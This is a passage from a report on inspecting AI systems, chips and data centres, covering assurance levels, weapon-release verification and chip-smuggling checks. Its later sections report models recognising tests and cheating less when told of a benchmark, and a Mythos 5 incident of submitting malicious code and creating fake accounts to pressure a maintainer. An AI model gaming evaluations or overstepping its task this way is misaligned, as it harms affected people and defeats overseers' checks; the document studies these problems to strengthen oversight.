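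A right to correct errors can easily become a right to approve the report. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's communications and legal teams had to review and approve what METR published. METR had more freedom at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Invited evaluators can therefore still publish unwelcome conclusions.

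Publishing the evidence is harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR had the right to say that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they cannot judge how well it supports the conclusions.

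A report on a military headquarters would need redactions too. The minister and cleared legislators could receive the full text, and the public could be told the number of inspections, violations and refusals. An arbitrator could settle disputes over what to remove.

After the deadline for corrections, inspectors should return without notice and repeat the check that the unit failed. They should sample only log entries made since the correction, because older entries would still show the fault.

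### How much assurance a visit can give

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Only the highest, AAL-4, includes regular unannounced inspections, and they consider that level not yet feasible.

| Level | Length | Access and methods | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Usually a few weeks | Remote access to a system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
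| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Log samples, computing records and wider interviews; auditors repeat some of the company's own tests | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

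The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates for the upper two levels assume significant investment soon after January 2026.

At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious discrepancies between a company's policies and its documents. They take most of the company's statements on trust, so they cannot detect deliberate concealment. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them, and they could detect hidden training runs, secret systems and selective disclosure. They could still miss a completely new method of evasion, chips tampered with before delivery, or an unknown flaw in the cryptographic tools.

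The main obstacles to AAL-4 seem to be its technical requirements, such as tamper-evident records across all of a company's computers. Arriving without notice requires no new technology. Ansari rates surprise inspections of data centres as deployable now, although they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A ministry could therefore carry out an AAL-1 or AAL-2 examination unannounced, but it could not rule out a second system hidden elsewhere.

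If the ministry's 20 yearly visits were all as thorough as an AAL-1 audit, they would cost about $6 million to $12 million a year. Most could cost less, since checking the version, settings and logs of one deployment takes less work than evaluating a new model. Qualified staff may be harder to find than money. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimated that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. That estimate covers only civilian audits.

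### Checking whether AI can fire a weapon

Inspectors examining a weapon may need to determine whether AI could fire it without a human decision. Reading all the software would take a long time and expose military secrets, and even skilled engineers often cannot understand what machine learning has produced. In February 2021 Matthew Mittelsteadt proposed a narrower inspection in CSET's *AI Verification*.

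The method divides a drone into its subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapons release. The states involved agree which subsystems to open to inspectors, and these are called "verification zones". The rest are "quarantine zones", which stay closed and which inspectors assume contain AI. To check that a human must authorise every shot, inspectors read the code of the weapons-release subsystem and trace where its commands can come from. The drone fails if a command to fire could come from a quarantine zone. It passes if the command can come only from an open subsystem that takes its orders from a human, and inspectors never need to see the navigation software.

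A checkpoint makes this easier. It is a small program that every command to the weapon must pass through, so inspectors can concentrate on its code. It could let a navigation AI send a target's coordinates but block any firing order from that AI.

Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many current weapons are too interconnected to divide up this way, so engineers would have to design the zones into new weapons. The greater openness could also help hackers. The method also establishes only where the command comes from. If AI on the ground recommends every target and the operator always presses the button, the drone will pass inspection even though the operator decides very little. Inspectors would need the operator's decision logs to find this out.

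The hardest problem is that the drone's owner could install new software after the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors record a hash of the code and check it again on their next visit. They should hash only the verification zone and its checkpoint, because hashing all the software would make every routine update to the navigation system look like a violation. Engineers could then keep improving navigation, and the checkpoint would still block any command to fire that came from the new software.

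But the owner could remove the checkpoint for a mission and restore it before the next visit, and the hashes would match. To address this, Mittelsteadt proposes a device that hashes the code from time to time and broadcasts the result. In combat, the broadcasts might reveal the drone's position, so it would be safer to store the results in a sealed recorder for inspectors to read later. The inspectors would also have to trust that the device was hashing the software that controlled the weapon.

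Mittelsteadt also proposed a sensor that would detect changes in the software by measuring the faint radiation that electronics emit. Researchers funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had used a similar technique to detect malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. On a drone, worn circuits or nearby jamming equipment could cause false alarms. The sensor was theoretical in 2021, and Mittelsteadt called for more research on the sensor and the zones.

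Since then, outside evaluators have begun to confirm which code is running in some commercial AI tests, as AVERI did in Google's pilot. This is much easier to do in a data centre than on a drone, which its owner can take apart in a hangar.

### Remote and on-site inspection

A remote inspection is cheaper and easier to repeat because inspectors can connect, run tests and export settings without travelling or disturbing many people. A company can provide a lot of access this way. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning.

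During a remote inspection, the host controls the connection and could direct inspectors to a copy of the system that follows the rules while staff use a different one. Inspectors on site can trace cables, ask about an unlisted computer and speak to staff in private. Visits are also the only way to inspect networks with no outside connection, which include some of the most sensitive military ones.

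Remote checks and visits work well together. Inspectors could check versions and settings remotely every few weeks, at unpredictable times, and use visits to find out whether the remote connection leads to the system people actually use. If the findings from a visit didn't match the remote results, the inspectorate would have to treat its earlier remote results from that site as unreliable.

### Limiting the disruption

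A commander who wants to postpone a visit should have to certify to a senior officer outside the unit that the visit would endanger an operation. The order to preserve records should still apply during the delay, and the unit should send a copy of its settings and logs to a rear headquarters as soon as it safely can. Only the minister should be able to extend the delay beyond, say, 30 days. A unit would then gain very little by falsely claiming that a visit would endanger an operation, because the records would survive.

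Visits also need a time limit, or inspectors will be tempted to keep searching until they find something. The six days METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI give a rough idea of what inspectors can do in a short visit. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of their findings, says they worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity. They examined only a narrow period and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes of the agents' behaviour, could take weeks or months.

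Two days might therefore be enough to check one deployment at a headquarters, and a week might be enough for a laboratory. Inspectors who find something serious could open a longer for-cause inspection under a new authorisation that states what they are looking for.

Inspectors can also choose less disruptive checks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that audits of models interfere most with a company's work and that their results go out of date fastest. Audits of logging, access controls and monitoring disrupt work less, and their results stay valid for longer. At a military unit, inspectors could concentrate on these and leave most model testing to colleagues inspecting the developer.

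Some checks require staff to interrupt a system, which can be dangerous. Inspectors should never ask staff to stop an air defence system while it is protecting people. They could examine a spare, or wait until another battery has taken over. A drone should be on the ground first, and a headquarters should have a manual procedure ready. Developers usually save a training run at intervals, so pausing just after a save would lose little work. The host's operators should always enter the commands while inspectors watch, so that an inspector's mistake does not cause an accident.

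### After a finding or a refusal

The response to a finding should depend on the danger and on whether anyone broke the rules deliberately. A missing week of logs might lead to a correction order with a deadline. If staff have switched off a safeguard on the targeting tool, the unit should stop using the tool until inspectors have confirmed that the safeguard is working again. If troops depend on a tool for their safety, the unit should be able to return to the last approved version instead of losing the tool.

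Inspectors should not decide alone whether to suspend a weapon, since they may not know what else protects the troops. A senior official outside the unit could decide within a day. If that official keeps a dangerous system in use, legislators with security clearances should receive the inspectors' finding and the official's reasons.

A contractor that caused the violation could lose a payment or have to repair the system at its own expense. The ministry could end the contract after repeated or deliberate violations. If it depends on a single supplier, however, it may not be able to do so, so it should agree in advance on smaller penalties that it is willing to impose.

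The penalty for refusing entry must be greater than the penalty a violator can expect if it lets inspectors in. Suppose, as before, that the penalty for a violation is ten times the gain from cheating and inspectors notice 70 per cent of violations. A unit with something to hide can then expect a penalty of seven times its gain if it lets them in. If the penalty for refusal were only five times the gain, the unit would refuse entry.

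When a company withholds access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, by treating the missing evidence as a reason to doubt the company's claims. They also want a fair way to settle disputes, because some refusals are justified. For example, a headquarters might show its settings and logs but withhold the names of informants. The inspectors should then list the names as unexamined and judge the rest normally.

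If a unit turns inspectors away altogether, the ministry should treat the refusal as a failed inspection and suspend the system unless the minister authorises continued use in writing. The inspectorate should report the refusal directly to legislators, because a minister who approved it has little reason to tell them.

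## Inspecting chips and data centres at short notice

Hardware is a good target for short-notice inspections because it is hard to hide quickly. An administrator can change a model's settings in minutes, while hiding ten thousand AI chips means packing them, shipping them and finding a building with enough electricity to run them. Inspectors can already check whether chips are where their owner claims, but they cannot yet reliably establish what the chips have computed.

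### Why hardware is a target

Developers train the most capable models on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. According to Ansari, this computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, governments can restrict access to it, and inspectors can count it.

Governments also care where the chips are. The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and Hong Kong, partly because its export rules cover goods that could add significantly to another country's military potential. An unlicensed chip found in either place may therefore be evidence of a violation, whatever it is computing.

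Chip inspections would reveal little about many weapons. Shavit (2023) acknowledges in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a developer can train a small model, such as one that recognises objects for a drone, on a few consumer chips. Once a large model exists, anyone who obtains a copy can run it on consumer hardware too. Inspecting chips helps enforce rules on who owns large amounts of computing power and what they train with it, but not rules on how soldiers use the trained models.

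### Confirming where chips are

The US agency that enforces export controls is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assess six ways in which BIS, exporters or outside auditors could check a chip's location, all of which could be in place within about a year:

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
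|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Not invasive | Companies can forge documents |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Visits are costly and need many staff |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup | The owner could substitute a fake video feed |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staff could stage the scene |
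| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | BIS would need a registry of chips and staff to receive them |
| Measuring signal delay | High | Not invasive | Chips cannot respond until someone has installed and connected them |

On-site inspectors would count the chips, check the serial numbers of a random sample, and compare both with what the company had reported. Visits could be scheduled or unannounced. Before a scheduled visit, the company would supply its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who would accompany the inspectors. Requesting this information before an unannounced visit would alert the company, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security would have to require companies to keep it up to date and on file at all times.

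BIS also lacks a good inventory. Its export records show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many are on site today. Most customers do not have to keep inventory logs, though a group of approved foreign data centres must keep them and report twice a year. Even a rough record can expose a violation. Inspectors can tell without serial numbers that something is wrong if a company has bought 20,000 chips and its only building has room for 2,000.

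In a video tour, an employee carries a camera through the data centre while an auditor gives instructions. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code, open a particular rack or find a chip with a given serial number. Unscripted requests rule out a recording and make a live AI-generated fake harder to produce. But the company knows the day of the tour in advance, so it has time to bring chips in from elsewhere.

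A server at a known location can measure signal delay by sending a coded challenge to a chip and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Ordinary internet routes are slower, and a smuggler with a fast private line could make a distant chip seem closer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that development would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, is developing a version of this technique.

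### Asking for a chip back

Under a random return request, BIS would draw a serial number from a registry and order the owner to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would confirm the chip's identity and send it back. If it arrived late or not at all, BIS would investigate or send inspectors.

The owner gets some notice, but preparing only some of its chips would not be enough, because the request could name any chip it owns. The deadline matters more, because a well-organised smuggler might be able to pull one chip out of a server in China and return it to Singapore within 48 hours. The flight from southern China takes only about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that owners should have to use an established courier such as FedEx. This would make it harder to post the chip from China, but a smuggler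 could still carry it across the border by hand and post it in Singapore, so a 24-hour deadline would be safer.

The claim that returns are a small burden is based on a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Technicians there replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips a year because of faults, which would mean nine replacements a year in a fleet of 2,000. Avellar and Grunewald infer that return requests would add only a small fraction to this routine work. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only about five replacements a year among the chips studied.

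The burden also depends on the size of the company's fleet. Suppose one in ten of a company's chips has been smuggled away. If BIS requests 29 chips at random, it has a 95 per cent chance of naming at least one that is missing, and the number of requests needed is almost the same for large and small companies. A company with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year anyway, so 29 more would add about 6 per cent. A company with 2,000 chips would go from nine removals a year to 38. BIS could reduce this burden by lending spare chips, as the paper proposes, or by spreading the requests over several years, though that would slow detection.

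### Replicas in the warehouse

A criminal case in New York shows how location checks could be fooled. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send restricted servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers while posing as their final user. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators shipped many of the servers to China and put thousands of non-working replicas in their place. They allegedly used the replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, and later staged some for a Commerce Department inspection.

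In October, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the broker had pleaded guilty and that the co-founder denied the charges. On 8 December, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against a fourth man, a Chinese citizen, and alleged that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military (*Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The department says one of the man's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026). Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia faces charges, according to *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees* (Ehsan, 2026). The remaining charges are unproven.

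If the allegations are true, the conspirators knew the inspection was coming and prepared for it, so an inspector who arrived unannounced would have been harder to fool. But surprise alone might not have been enough. Someone who already owns thousands of replicas can leave them in the warehouse all year, and an inspector who only reads labels will miss them even on frequent, unannounced visits.

Inspectors therefore also have to check that the equipment is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether machines work and examining labels for signs of tampering. They also recommend checking the credentials of everyone who meets the inspectors, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This takes longer than reading a serial number,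 so inspectors could read hundreds of labels and run the full test on a random sample. If one server in ten were a replica, 29 tests would again give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Servers in a warehouse have no power or network connection, so the inspectors would need to bring test equipment or take the sample to a data centre. Embassy staff would need the same equipment to check returned chips, because otherwise an owner could send them a replica.

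### Looking for forbidden training

A chip can be genuine, in the right building, and still be training a model that the rules forbid. In 2023 Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to find out by sampling chips at random:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model that the chip is holding in its memory. The chip stores a hash of the copy, which the owner cannot alter.
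2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors draw chips at random from a directory of owners. They visit the chips or have them brought to a neutral site, check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for physical tampering.
4. The developer produces the training record that matches each hash. Inspectors confirm that it is genuine by repeating short stretches of the training on an isolated set of computers that both sides trust. They then check whether the run broke the rules.

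The copies have to be taken at random times because a developer who knew when the next one was due could swap in a harmless model just beforehand. The inspectors never see the raw data or the model, since both stay inside the trusted computers.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a rule forbids training runs of more than about 10²⁵ operations, the size above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The company could complete such a run in a year with 314 chips, or 0.314 per cent of its fleet. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the 314 will have saved at least one in the past 30 days. A chip drawn at random therefore has a 0.298 per cent chance (0.314 × 0.95) of holding evidence of the run. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors would need to check n chips, where (1 − 0.00298)ⁿ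 = 0.1. This gives 771 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days.

Finishing the run faster would not help the company. To finish in 30 days it would need about 3,800 chips, and a single monthly sample of 63 chips would still have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one with evidence.

The method works best for the largest runs. Inspectors would need only 60 samples a year to detect a run about 13 times as big, but about 24,300, or nearly a quarter of the fleet, to detect one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The calculation also covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because copies from the first half of a forbidden run look just like copies from a permitted one. Inspectors could correct for this by halving the size they test for, which would roughly double the sample.

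Even 771 chips is 0.77 per cent of the fleet, well above the 0.45 per cent that technicians in Illinois replaced in a year. Visiting the data centre would probably be less disruptive than having so many chips sent away. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, would be enough for a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

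The arithmetic is sound, but much of the technology does not exist. Shavit conceded that nobody could reliably tell training from other heavy computing on the same chips, and that researchers had already found ways to fake the kind of training record the method depends on. Many chips sold before 2023 lacked the necessary security features and might be impossible to upgrade.

Later work has not removed these obstacles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could probably get round checks built into chips until researchers made substantial progress. It also considered separate devices that would monitor the traffic between chips or the chips' power use. Engineers could add some to existing chips, but these devices too pose unsolved problems. In April 2026 Ansari ranked proof of training among the least mature methods. He also cited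 an estimate that metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

One partial substitute is software that recognises AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that it has been 95 per cent accurate in tests, but the tests were done in cooperative conditions, and no one has systematically tried to fool it. Inspectors could use it to decide where to look, but a negative result would not prove compliance.

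### Chips that nobody has declared

A random draw cannot select undeclared chips, just as it cannot select systems missing from an inventory. Inspectors might discover that a declared chip is missing from Malaysia and infer that it is somewhere else, but the sample will not help them find it. The sample also provides no information about chips that were never on the list.

The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. According to Avellar and Grunewald, this contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the early 1990s. The agency then began to consider everything it knew about a state's nuclear capabilities, instead of only confirming what the state had reported.

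The most useful additional evidence about chips would come from the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so a consortium of governments could count their output and record each sale. Suppose the records show that 100,000 chips went to one country, and their owners can account for only 92,000, including broken ones. The missing 8,000 would justify a for-cause investigation, starting with the last recorded holder. Chips sold before the accounting began would remain untracked, and inspectors could not rule out training runs small enough to use only those chips.

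A large data centre is hard to conceal because it uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared sensors can detect from a distance. Inspectors would still have to establish whether the building held AI chips, and a violator could spread its chips over many small sites. Baker and colleagues would therefore add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

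Undeclared sites are an especially serious problem in defence, because armed forces have legitimate reasons to keep the location and size of their data centres secret. A ministry could give its own inspectorate the full list of sites in confidence, to compare with purchase records and electricity bills. A foreign inspectorate would have to rely much more on factory records and intelligence.

### Staff shortages and the Chip Security Act

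BIS could not carry out many of these checks itself. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated, and doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the 2027 fiscal year would be enough. They propose that private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet. If exporters chose and paid the auditors, the auditors would have a reason to avoid awkward findings, so it would be better for BIS to assign them, preferably at random.

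They also suggest using signal delay as a continuous first check and saving on-site visits for high-risk exports and anomalies. This would make good use of a small staff, though BIS should reserve some visits for chips that appear to be in order, in case a smuggler has fooled the delay check.

Congress may soon require checks of some kind. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that on-site audits are only one of about four mechanisms that would qualify, and that the text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise,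 fears that owners would move incriminating chips before the auditors arrived. The word "periodic" probably allows the department to choose random dates but does not require it to.

Early in December the Chip Security Act became part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed the chip measures. Negotiators released the defence bill on 8 December. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), it was due before the House Rules Committee the next day, ahead of final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, said passage was expected within days.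 As of 9 December the Act was not yet law, and the negotiators may have changed the committee's wording on audits.

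## When the AI system can tell it is being tested

An AI model may recognise an inspection as a test even when the inspection surprises everyone at a headquarters. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The wording of a test question can be enough to distinguish it from ordinary work, since an invented case may be too tidy or pose a dilemma that no officer would type. If the model then behaves better than it does for the officers, the inspectors will describe behaviour that occurs only during inspections.

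Keeping the date and the questions secret does not prevent an AI system from recognising a test. In Google's double-blind pilot, the company could not see the questions, but the model still had to read them.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

There is good evidence that language models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of AI models at work came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer did better than its predecessors.

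These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer does not show whether it had recognised the test while working on the original task.

Researchers can also count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. This count is a minimum for how often the model recognises a test, because it may do so without writing about it. The count also depends on the test and on what qualifies as a mention. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" in its count.

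The evidence that models behave differently because they recognise a test is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 openly available models on the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18 per cent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to about 13 per cent when the introduction mentioned a grader, as one would expect if models behave better in tests. But it fell slightly further, to about 12 per cent, when the introduction said the situation was real. The paper also compared models' ability to recognise tests with several measures of how their behaviour changed, and only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant.

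Inspectors therefore cannot assume that a model that recognises a test is changing its behaviour in response, but they cannot rule this out either. At least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

### What the Mythos 5.2 figures count

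The most striking recent figures are for an Anthropic model released in two forms in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both forms are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards than Mythos against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a version of Mythos before its release and discussed its results in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic carried out its own audit, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes and criticises. A third test, on Fable, comes from peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The three counted different things:

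| Test | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, pre-release Mythos 5.2 | Runs in which the model considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% |
| Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, quoted by cheema | Transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked a belief that it was in a test to a choice it made | 43% |
| peralice, Fable 5.2 | Runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut, without and with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark | 34% without, 7% with |

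凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a figure of 96 per cent in its account of the institute's findings. This figure measures how often the model thought about whether it was being tested, so it would include a run in which the model raised the possibility and dismissed it. An inspector would also want to know how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If it has the thought in 96 per cent of real tasks as well, the thought does not help to distinguish tests from real use.

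Anthropic's figure is closer to a measure of changed behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's belief that it was being tested to "a concrete choice or action". Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Anthropic models. But cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how far the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The choice might have been to refuse a dangerous request or to word an answer more carefully.

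Anthropic acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested affects the company's confidence in its safety findings. It still rated the risk from misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. The rating had been "very low" until the summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version attributes the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

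Only the third test compared behaviour directly. Adding one line about a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. A drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make an inspection much less likely to detect cheating. If inspectors ran five such cases, their chance of seeing the model cheat at least once would fall from 87 to 30 per cent.

The result may not hold elsewhere, and the effect on other tasks is probably smaller. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, used a single artificial task, and picked the comparison that had been most revealing in earlier experiments. The 34 per cent figure may also not reflect real use, because the model may have suspected a test before anyone told it.

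### Bad behaviour in a supposed simulation

A model may also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

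Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

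This advice matters for military inspections because armed forces run many exercises that closely resemble operations. A planning tool that ignores its limits whenever it takes a scenario for an exercise could also ignore them in a real operation that it mistakes for one. Inspectors should therefore give a failure almost full weight even if the system recognised the test, but give less weight to a pass.

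A pass is also harder to explain when the system can tell it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the evaluation.

### Sampling records of real use

Inspectors can avoid much of the problem by examining what the model did for its real users. That work is already finished, so a model that recognises the inspection cannot go back and improve it. At the headquarters, inspectors would already be sampling the tool's log to see how officers handled its recommendations. They could use the same sample to judge the tool itself, by checking whether it mentioned the school beside a target or cited an image that did not exist.

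If the tool makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 recommendations, inspectors need about 30,000 records for a 95 per cent chance of including one. At two minutes each, reading them would take 1,000 hours. Another AI model could do the first reading. If it recognised 80 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the sound records, people would have about 300 records to read, which would take ten hours. The chance of catching at least one mistake would fall only to 91 per cent.

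That calculation assumes the AI reviewer misses mistakes at random, but the reviewer may miss one kind every time. UK AISI used an automated reviewer to look for cheating in its own tests, and for this reason it treats the counts as lower bounds. Reviewers that rely on a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

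Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside assessors sample the records that a company's own monitor has flagged. This finds trouble efficiently, but inspectors who looked only at flagged records would never learn what the monitor had missed, so they should also sample the rest at random.

Real records also contain secrets and private information, such as the names of informants or a soldier's questions about an illness. Brundage and colleagues propose letting only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on site and under strict confidentiality, or having an AI tool analyse it and report a summary. Inspectors could run the reviewing software inside a classified network and take away only totals and a few cleared extracts. At least one inspector should be able to read the originals to check that the summary is accurate.

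A larger gap is that records cover only past use. Two years of peacetime records provide no evidence of how a tool would select targets in a war, so inspectors can study that only by testing it.

### Rebuilding tests from real tasks

A test is harder to recognise if most of it is real. In a method proposed by OpenAI researchers and described by Li and colleagues, testers take a genuine conversation, remove the model's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. At the headquarters, inspectors could take last month's requests, run them through the version now in service and look for answers that break the rules. They could also change one detail, such as adding a school to the map.

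Older replies left in the conversation can still make it look different from the model's ordinary work. Li and colleagues found that which model had produced a real conversation accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Replacing up to nine of the latest messages did not remove the effect. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one being tested. A unit that has stayed with one supplier can do this easily, but one that has just changed supplier has no suitable records yet.

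Rebuilding a past task is also harder when an AI agent carried it out. The agent may have searched a database, opened files and sent messages, so inspectors would need a copy of the database as it stood that day. Any missing file could make the copy look artificial. Slipping test cases into the live system would be more convincing but too dangerous.

Inspectors can check how realistic their test cases are by mixing them with cases from real use and asking the model to tell them apart. A score near 0.5, about what guessing would give, would be reassuring. Li and colleagues argue that a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted, though they concede that nobody has established whether models answer such questions honestly.

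### Comparing tests with service

Inspectors can also measure the gap between the model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour in service. Nayan and colleagues calculate it as the difference in a safety measure between two matched situations, one of which looks more like a test. Suppose there is a school nearby in 100 test cases and 100 real cases, and the targeting tool mentions it in 95 of the test cases but only 80 of the real ones. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 24 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the tool had mentioned the school in 90 of the real cases, the gap would be 5 points, and 100 cases of each kind would be too few to distinguish it from zero.

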